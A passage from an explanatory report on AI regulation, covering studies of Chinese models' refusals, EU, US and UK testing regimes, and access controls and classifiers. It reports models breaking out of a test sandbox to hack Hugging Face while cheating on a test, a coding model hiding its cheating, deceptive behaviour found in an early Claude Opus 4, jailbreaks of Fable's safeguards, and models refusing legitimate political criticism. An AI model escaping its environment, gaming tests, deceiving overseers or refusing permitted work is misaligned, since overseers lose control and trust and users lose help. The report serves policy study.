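When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models often deflected requests without refusing them, by sending the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. Deflections made up 23% of answers to political requests in Chinese but only 2% in English. In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and those about other countries was 18 percentage points for explicit refusals alone and 32 points with deflections included. An auditor who looked only for refusals would miss much of this behaviour,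 and the standard's 5% limit on refusals might encourage deflection.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) looked for an even less noticeable form, omission, in which a model answers but leaves out something most other models mention. They studied how 14 older models from China, Russia and Western countries described 2,371 political figures. They found both refusals and omissions in models from every region, mostly on subjects close to the provider's home audience.

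### Whether the rules caused it

Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models treat China differently, but they state that their experiment cannot show that regulation caused the refusals. Models of different origin differ in their training data, design and developers' choices as well as in the rules they face.

This limit matters because the American models also refused far more often when a request concerned China, although they did not need the Chinese regulator's approval. They may have learned that organising a protest in China can endanger the person asking. A government can also influence models it does not regulate through their training data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

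Comparisons between countries are weak evidence that Chinese models single out politics. Liu and colleagues matched political requests with non-political ones of similar severity and found that the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger on the political ones. But when they shuffled the country labels among the eight models, a difference at least that large appeared in 24% of cases. The original difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

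The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused much less often than the three later Chinese models. This is only weak evidence that the Measures increased refusals, because it rests on one early model from an academic project, which may have had different priorities. Neither study compares models from before and after the national standard took effect.

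The best evidence that the rules change models comes from accounts of how officials apply them. Lawyers told Bit Wise that companies kept fine-tuning until the regulator was satisfied. According to a regulator's report quoted by Pan and Xu, BaiChuan dropped questionable data sources during a 2025 enforcement campaign, and other companies improved their blocking of political and pornographic content. The regulator has an interest in making its campaigns look effective, and the lawyers were describing their clients' experience from memory. But both accounts describe companies changing their systems under pressure from the regulator, and the observed refusals are what one would expect from such changes. The rules very probably contribute to the refusals, though nobody has measured how much.

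### Refusing too much

DeepSeek once refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, although such a request does not seem to be what the standard means by "obviously extreme". They suspect that a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong caused the refusal.

Liu and colleagues found the same excess on a larger scale. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone, such as help with writing an opinion piece. The models seemed able to distinguish criticising from organising. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify most of the requests about organising people in China.

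The 5% limit on wrong refusals is supposed to prevent this, but companies write the questions for that test. They can meet the requirement to cover China's history and political system with questions such as "When was the People's Republic founded?", without including a citizen's request for help with an article criticising pension reform. A company also has more to fear from one forbidden answer that spreads online than from many needless refusals, which only the people who asked will see. Liu and colleagues consider this kind of precaution a plausible explanation, but could not separate it from the effects of training data or of safety training on other subjects.

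### Restrictions that travel with the weights

China's filing rules do not cover services that its companies run abroad. Yet *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots closely followed Beijing's official positions when testers asked questions in Chinese from accounts set to New York. A company may not think that maintaining a separate model for foreign users is worth the cost.

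Open weights can carry the restrictions to services that no Chinese company runs. The privately run copies of DeepSeek-R1 mentioned earlier are better evidence of this than the study by Liu and colleagues. They could not tell whether refusals came from the weights or from filters on a company's server, and they counted blocks by a provider's platform as refusals. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, the restrictions also passed to other models trained on R1's outputs. A foreign start-up could therefore build on a Chinese model and unknowingly pass on its restrictions.

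The Chinese standard measures what the model outputs before any filtering, which makes companies more likely to build restrictions into the weights. If it tested the finished service instead, companies could pass by adding filters and publish less restricted weights. People who download the weights can leave the filters out, whereas removing a restriction from the weights takes fine-tuning. A government that wants a restriction to last therefore has reason to require it in the weights.

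### Who writes the list

Critics object that a state can use a test with a pass mark for whatever aims it has. The same 90% threshold covers inciting ethnic hatred and harming the national image. A government that already has the power to keep models off the market can ban a new subject just by adding it to the list of prohibited content.

Supporters of pass marks can reply that other safety rules are also open to abuse. People still want governments to license medicines, even though a government can abuse the power to license newspapers. Much of the Chinese list would be uncontroversial elsewhere, including the items on discrimination, privacy and endangering health. The 2024 document also told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or be used to make biological weapons, although none of these is listed separately among the 31 risks.

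The reply is strongest where people outside the government can check the standard. A pharmacist can look up a child's dose and show that a regulator graded an answer wrongly, and a company could take that evidence to an independent court. The item on harming the national image has no such reference, so it means whatever officials decide. A company that cannot predict their decision will probably train its model to refuse more than the rule requires.

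Some Chinese officials worry that heavy regulation would leave the country's AI industry in the second tier, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). CSET's translators doubt that the government can enforce the standard's stricter requirements while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and replacing their models so quickly. The standard requires companies to reassess a model after an important update, but companies carry out the first assessment themselves.

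## Evaluation requirements in the European Union, the United States and Britain

Governments in Europe and the United States also want developers to test advanced models before release, but none has published a pass mark like China's. Some rules only require a company to test its model and report the results. Others hold the company to a limit it chose itself, or let officials order changes after a bad result.

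### How a required test can change a model

A required test can change a model when the tester reports a fault and the developer repairs it, either in the weights θ or in the prompts and filters c. Someone then repeats the test, and the developer or a regulator decides whether to release the model. The retest is easy to skip, but it matters because repairs can fail. When OpenAI tried to stop a coding model from cheating, the model learned to hide its cheating.

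A rule that requires only testing and reporting lets the developer decide whether to repair and retest the model. The company with the unsafe dosing chatbot stood to lose less by keeping the faulty model than by retraining it. Reporting its test results to a regulator does not change that unless the regulator or the customers respond. But if the regulator can keep the chatbot off the market until it passes a retest, the company could lose all its profit from the product. If that profit is €1 million a year, spending €200,000 on retraining is much cheaper.

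### What EU law requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to have a copyright policy, the training-data summary discussed earlier, and technical documentation that includes how the provider tested the model and the results. The AI Office can ask for the technical documentation. Article 53 does not prescribe any test or require a good result.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI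 obligations under the AI Act*, although the Commission is reviewing that threshold.

Article 55 does not define acceptable risk. Companies that choose to sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) set their own definitions. Before releasing a model, each company must identify the risks, analyse them using tests and other evidence, and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the process.

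The company measures most risks against its own tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. A tier for cyberattacks might begin when a model can break into a well-defended network without help. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company must also leave a safety margin in case tests are faulty or safeguards fail. It must justify all this to the AI Office, but it is the first to judge whether its model is within the limit it set.

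Every signatory has to consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The code's requirements for testing are fairly demanding. Testers should have suitable access to the model, which can include its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Testers must also check whether the safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. Independent external evaluators must test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The second exception could prove generous, because a public call lasting 20 business days can count towards a sufficient search.

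Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead. The report includes the model's behaviour specification, its system prompt, and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can therefore compare what the company intended with what the model did, although five examples are far too few to estimate an error rate.

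Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, and signing does not conclusively prove compliance.

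These requirements would do little for people who ask the invented chatbot about children's doses. The company probably used far less computing power than the threshold, and wrong doses are not among the four risks. The code lists hallucination as a possible source of risk, but a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons will not include questions about paracetamol for toddlers. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which cover some medical products, would suit this case better, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

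### What the Commission can do after a bad result

Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, lets the AI Office test a model or appoint independent experts to do so if the provider's answers are insufficient or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Act's scientific panel, which has 60 independent members, can prompt such an investigation.

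Outside testers often get only limited access to a model, which makes their tests less rigorous. But under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand the weights, the source code and access to the computers that run the model, up to everything the company's own employees can use. It can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company cannot see the test questions or train the model on them.

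If testing reveals a serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict sales of the model or have it withdrawn or recalled. *Article 93* calls these measures "requests", but under *Article 101* a company that does not comply risks the same fine as for a missing training-data summary. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has provisionally found that the company broke the Act.

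The EU can therefore block a model, but companies do not need its approval before release. Officials have to notice a problem, gather enough evidence and decide to act, often while people are already using the model.

### The first safety requests

The AI Office's first requests for information also covered safety. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The error may come from a post that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, published that weekend, which is quoted in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026).

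Virkkunen later said that the Commission sent the safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission asked how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor those models after release. It also sent guidance on carrying out outside evaluations.

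In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were trying to cheat on the test they were taking, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents with its own models.

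On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that officials were still analysing the replies to the first requests. The Commission's questions may have led companies to take outside testing more seriously, but there is no public evidence yet that any model was changed as a result.

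The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan says its evaluation unit has 36 people, while a Commission official told Soares that 38 of the Office's 145 staff worked on AI safety. Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

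If testing one model for one risk took six people 20 business days, a unit of 38 people doing nothing else could run roughly 70 such tests a year, enough to check about 17 models for all four risks. That might cover the leading developers' main models, but not every new version.

### Federal testing in the United States

Federal testing in the United States is formally voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and later renegotiated them, then added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements let officials test models before and after release.

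On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a framework under which companies could give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that this is not a licensing requirement. It also classifies the process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

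Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that only participating companies will learn the framework's details. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November. Outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, what counts as a bad result or what happens after one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

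There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them and a detailed cyberattack test could help attackers. But the government could publish the consequences of a bad result without revealing the questions.

Companies may also have less choice than "voluntary" implies. In June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they returned. This gives developers a strong incentive to fix any problems government testers find. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the result is a licensing system in practice. Officials can act on a bad test result under such a system, but developers cannot find out in advance how safe a model has to be.

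### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they test for and will address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

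Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A promise in the framework to withhold a model above a certain level of risk is therefore enforceable, although the law itself sets no limit on risk and gives no official the power to stop a release. The developer can change the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The penalty may encourage companies to write vague promises, since precise ones are easier to break.

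An early dispute was about this kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI, which had written the framework, replied that those safeguards were required only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, and that it had complied.

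New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

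### Britain's cyber tests

No British law requires developers to use the government's AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with the companies and cannot stop a release. Its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) describes how two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network. Both took control of it without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

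The models had the advantage of running with their safeguards off and facing no active defenders, and a mistake in the institute's setup gave them extra access at the start. Switching off the safeguards is a sensible way to test capability, because a criminal might get around them. The test doesn't show how often the public version would refuse to help with an attack, or whether it would ever start one unasked.

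OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never beat this network, but it was one of the two models involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody had asked for. Real companies may be easier targets than a hardened test network, so a model that fails the hardest capability test can still do damage if it has the wrong disposition. A regulator that relied on this test alone would have underestimated the risk from Sol.

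The British government does not intend to legislate soon. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before an AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

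The table shows who judges a test result under each arrangement and what can follow.

| Arrangement | Must anyone test? | Who decides whether the result is good enough | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 53 | No, but the provider must document its tests | The provider | Nothing automatic |
| EU, Article 55 and the code of practice | Yes | The provider first, then the Commission if it disagrees | More safeguards and a retest; restriction, recall or fines |
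| US federal agreements and framework | No | Not public | Not public |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, by methods the developer chooses | The developer | A penalty if the developer breaks its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes, by methods the developer chooses | The developer | Much the same as in California |
| British testing | No | The developer | The developer may act on the findings |

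### When outside testers changed a model

Outside testers have prompted changes before release even without legal powers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two government bodies tested early versions of the filters that stop its models from helping with dangerous weapons. They found several ways around the filters. Anthropic fixed most of these weaknesses individually, but one led it to redesign part of the system.

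OpenAI gives a similar account in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). British testers sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to technical fixes or policy changes. American testers found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The product was already on the market, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

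Most of these repairs changed the filters and surrounding software, which are part of c, but one in 2025 involved the weights. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much deceptive behaviour that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic traced much of this behaviour to a training fault and released a later version that it considered largely free of it. Anthropic's own staff had noticed similar behaviour, so Apollo's findings may not have been decisive.

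These cases are good evidence that testing can lead to repairs, but much weaker evidence of how often it does, because developers chose which cases to publish and are unlikely to publicize findings they ignored. These developers had also invited the testers, so they were probably more willing than most to act on the results.

### METR's review of Anthropic

An independent review published in October 2026 raises doubts about how much such repairs have reduced the most serious risks. METR, a research group that evaluates advanced models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training, which tries to give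 a model the right dispositions.

METR also called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After Anthropic showed METR some examples withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review is compatible with the repairs described above, because testers can find a gap in a filter and a developer can close it without anyone knowing whether the model would behave well in untested situations. But if risk is low mainly because models have limited capability, the reassurance lasts only until they become more capable, which may not take long. The British institute first saw a model beat its small, weakly defended network in April 2026, and by December two models had beaten its hardest network.

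METR's access also matters for the design of testing rules. The public report would have given readers too favourable a view of Anthropic's monitoring. An evaluator with the right to see internal evidence could correct that view, which a rule requiring only publication would not have done.

### The case for a power to block

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The plan would require leading developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

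Competition is one reason to make tests binding. Virkkunen warned in October that companies under pressure from rivals might release products they had not tested enough. A developer that delays a model to fix it may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a rule that applies to both removes much of that disadvantage.

The plan also covers training and use inside the company, where a check before release comes too late. The US government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that Sol had attacked Hugging Face from one of the company's own test environments, the kind of accident that checking what customers receive would not prevent.

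Supporters of binding tests often compare them with drug approval. An American drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so a lack of evidence counts against the company. Under the EU's rules for AI models, the Commission must find a breach or a serious risk before it can intervene. If METR is right that current methods cannot confidently rule out misalignment, a strict approval system might keep the most capable models off the market, while the present system lets companies release them until someone shows that they are dangerous.

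In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of American drug regulation, and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying drug approval would fit advanced AI poorly. The product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies besides the developer influence how a model behaves in use. A drug company can run a trial of one dose for one disease, whereas a chatbot answers questions on almost anything and its operator can change the system prompt within hours. They thought that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of regulation might overcome some of these problems.

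### Objections to binding tests

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The case for outside testing doesn't depend on Amodei's motives, but the concern is reasonable because a large developer can spread the cost of a testing department over far more customers than a new company can, and evaluators who work inside a company may come to depend on its goodwill. Lawmakers can reduce the first problem by exempting smaller developers, as California does. To address the second, before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

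Delaying a release will often be a greater burden than running the tests. The EU code sets a minimum testing period of about a month, during which the developer earns nothing from the new model and users go without its benefits. If the model can find security flaws, defenders would also have to wait to use it.

The methods are immature too, so a binding test will block some safe models and pass some dangerous ones. Suppose that 5 of 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It would correctly stop 4 models, wrongly stop 9 or 10, and let one dangerous model through. Let H be the average harm from releasing a dangerous model and C the cost of wrongly delaying a safe one. Ignoring the cost of the tests, blocking every flagged model is worthwhile if

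4H > 9.5C

or if H is more than about 2.4 times C. If each wrongful delay costs €50 million, the average harm would have to exceed about €119 million. That is a low bar for a catastrophic cyberattack but a high one for an occasional rude answer. Even a fairly poor test can therefore justify a delay when the possible harm is extreme. However, nobody knows the real error rates of current tests for misalignment, and a pass might make people overconfident about the one dangerous model that got through.

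Secrecy makes it harder to correct such errors. If officials block a model because of a classified test, outsiders cannot check whether the decision was right or whether officials treated a competitor the same way. The EU code partly addresses this for tests after release. Companies must give enough independent evaluators free access and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. A government could keep its most dangerous test material secret and still publish the limit, the type of test and the reasons for its decision.

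Any fixed test will also go out of date. The British institute can no longer use its hardest network to distinguish the strongest models, because both of those it tested in December beat the network every time. Facchini's hiring study, described earlier, found that a result can expire within a year even if the test stays the same. The EU code deals with this by requiring state-of-the-art methods, without naming particular tests, and by making companies reassess their models as circumstances change. Its requirements can keep up with the technology, but developers have a harder time knowing whether they have complied than Chinese companies, which have a 90% pass mark to meet.

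## Access controls

A developer that doubts a model is safe for everyone can offer it only to some people. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos.

The most important of these safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. If a Fable user asks for help breaking into a network, a classifier stops Fable from answering and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice of the switch. A security engineer with access to Mythos can send the same request and get the full model's answer.

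The two groups share the weights θ but have different deployment conditions c. Access controls are therefore useful against misuse, where the harm depends on who is asking, but do little about errors such as the unsafe doses, which are wrong whoever asks.

Some access schemes do involve different weights. According to Claw Times, OpenAI gives its most trusted security customers GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant trained to be more permissive. ITPro reports that Anthropic experimented with reducing the hacking abilities of Claude Opus 4.7 itself.

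### From hosting to account bans

Nearly all access controls depend on hosting. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, or a cloud company's, and people send requests through a website or an API. Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, called this "structured access" in 2022. The provider can examine each request, decline to answer it and close the sender's account. A developer loses that control once it publishes the weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

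In a staged release, the developer widens the audience step by step and watches for problems. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four successively larger versions over nine months. It could stop between steps, but it could not withdraw a version once people had downloaded the weights. If the model had been hosted, OpenAI could also have withdrawn access to versions it had already released.

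Trusted-user programmes let vetted people do more with a model than the public can. OpenAI's programme has three tiers. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards, and verified defenders get narrower safeguards that allow work such as analysing malware. Users in the top tier can also test the security of systems by carrying out controlled attacks on them.

Such programmes need identity checks. When the government told Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

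Monitoring can catch an attacker who splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent, so Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable, Mythos and later models of similar ability for 30 days. It says that it does not train models on this data and that it logs every time an employee looks at it. Business customers who want no record kept have to use a weaker model.

These measures are stronger together than separately. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts at a certain attack, and treat the attempts as independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

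1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker reaches even odds after 69 attempts. If the provider closes an account after five blocked attempts, the chance of success per account is about 5%, and the attacker needs 14 accounts for even odds. An identity check makes each account harder to get. Real attempts are not independent, however, because a wording that works once will probably work again, and attackers share what they find.

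### Correcting a model after release

Hosting also lets a provider repair a model that people are already using. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives an example. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, then trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour. The government tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic installed the classifier on its servers, so when Fable returned on 1 July, every user's requests went through it without anyone having to download anything.

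The repair took a little over two weeks and changed c. Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* reports that the underlying model was essentially the same. A provider can likewise change the system prompt or the weights for everyone. The company with the dosing chatbot could tell the model today to decline questions about children, add a filter next week and replace the weights next month, without its customers doing anything.

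Mistakes reach everyone just as quickly. Anthropic's new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and customers could not keep the old one. The unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt reached users in the same way.

### Four restrictions in 2026

The US government and the leading developers used access controls several times in 2026, on very different authority.

| Date | Restriction | Who decided | Legal basis | What changed |
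|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview goes only to selected organisations | Anthropic | None needed | The audience |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go out of service | The Commerce Department, for foreign nationals; Anthropic extended it to everyone | Export control law, read in a new way | The audience, then Fable's filters |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 goes only to about 20 companies | OpenAI, at the White House's request | No published order | The audience |
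| 30 November | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Anthropic | None needed | The audience, until the filters improve |

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco so that they could look for flaws in their own products before attackers did, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction necessary, noting in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

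The June withdrawal began three days after Fable's release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, without details of the security concern. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

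The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has regularly used such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on another that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

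The law firm Mayer Brown considers the reasoning new in two ways. The department treated the model itself as a controlled item, whereas an earlier rule had covered only weights. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had that power already. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

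On 26 June the department let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Everyone could use Fable again the next day, but Mythos stayed restricted. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

OpenAI faced no such order, but two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6, the government's first request of this kind before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each of the roughly 20 companies in the preview. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that approvals were happening "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026).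 OpenAI said it would continue testing during the preview. It released the model to the public on 9 July, a day after news that the administration had cleared it.

Anthropic's November pause was its own decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says the pause covers new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says it covers some frontier models and lasts until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse improve. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. A company that can end a pause whenever it likes has made a weaker commitment than one that needs a regulator's agreement. The pause may still set Anthropic back. Amodei has said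 that holding back Mythos from February to June probably lost the company much of its lead of several months.

Developers can also delay a release because of the model's own behaviour rather than the risk of misuse. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Releasing a model with this fault to fewer people gives it fewer chances to do damage, but fixing the fault requires changing the model's weights or what it can access.

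### How much misuse the controls stop

The best figures on Fable's safeguards come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that they work. It says the new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. It also says an unnamed outside partner made harmful hacking requests using 30 publicly known ways of evading safeguards, and Fable complied with none of the requests. More than 1,000 hours of attempts in a public bounty programme produced no "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

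Some of the evidence that reflects badly on Anthropic is more convincing, because the company had no reason to invent it. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short period of testing before the launch. Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards within days of the launch. Anthropic thinks no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

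Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the federal testing centre, agree that both the old and the new versions of the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". That endorsement has come only through Anthropic, and CIO Dive also attributes it to the company. A published CAISI report with its methods and error rates would be much better evidence.

All of these results measure how well a filter resists testers. Neither of Anthropic's posts on Fable gives the number of real attacks the filters stopped, the number of accounts Anthropic banned or the share of flagged requests that were harmless. The company says the filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, but nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from that figure without knowing how many of those sessions were attacks.

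The filters could interrupt many harmless sessions for each attack they stop. If 100 of every million sessions are real attacks, and the filters flag 99 of them along with 4% of all other sessions, they would interrupt about 40,000 harmless sessions, or roughly 400 for each attack stopped. That could still be worthwhile if the attacks are serious and the other users get a decent answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it deliberately set the filters to catch requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still gets nothing dangerous.

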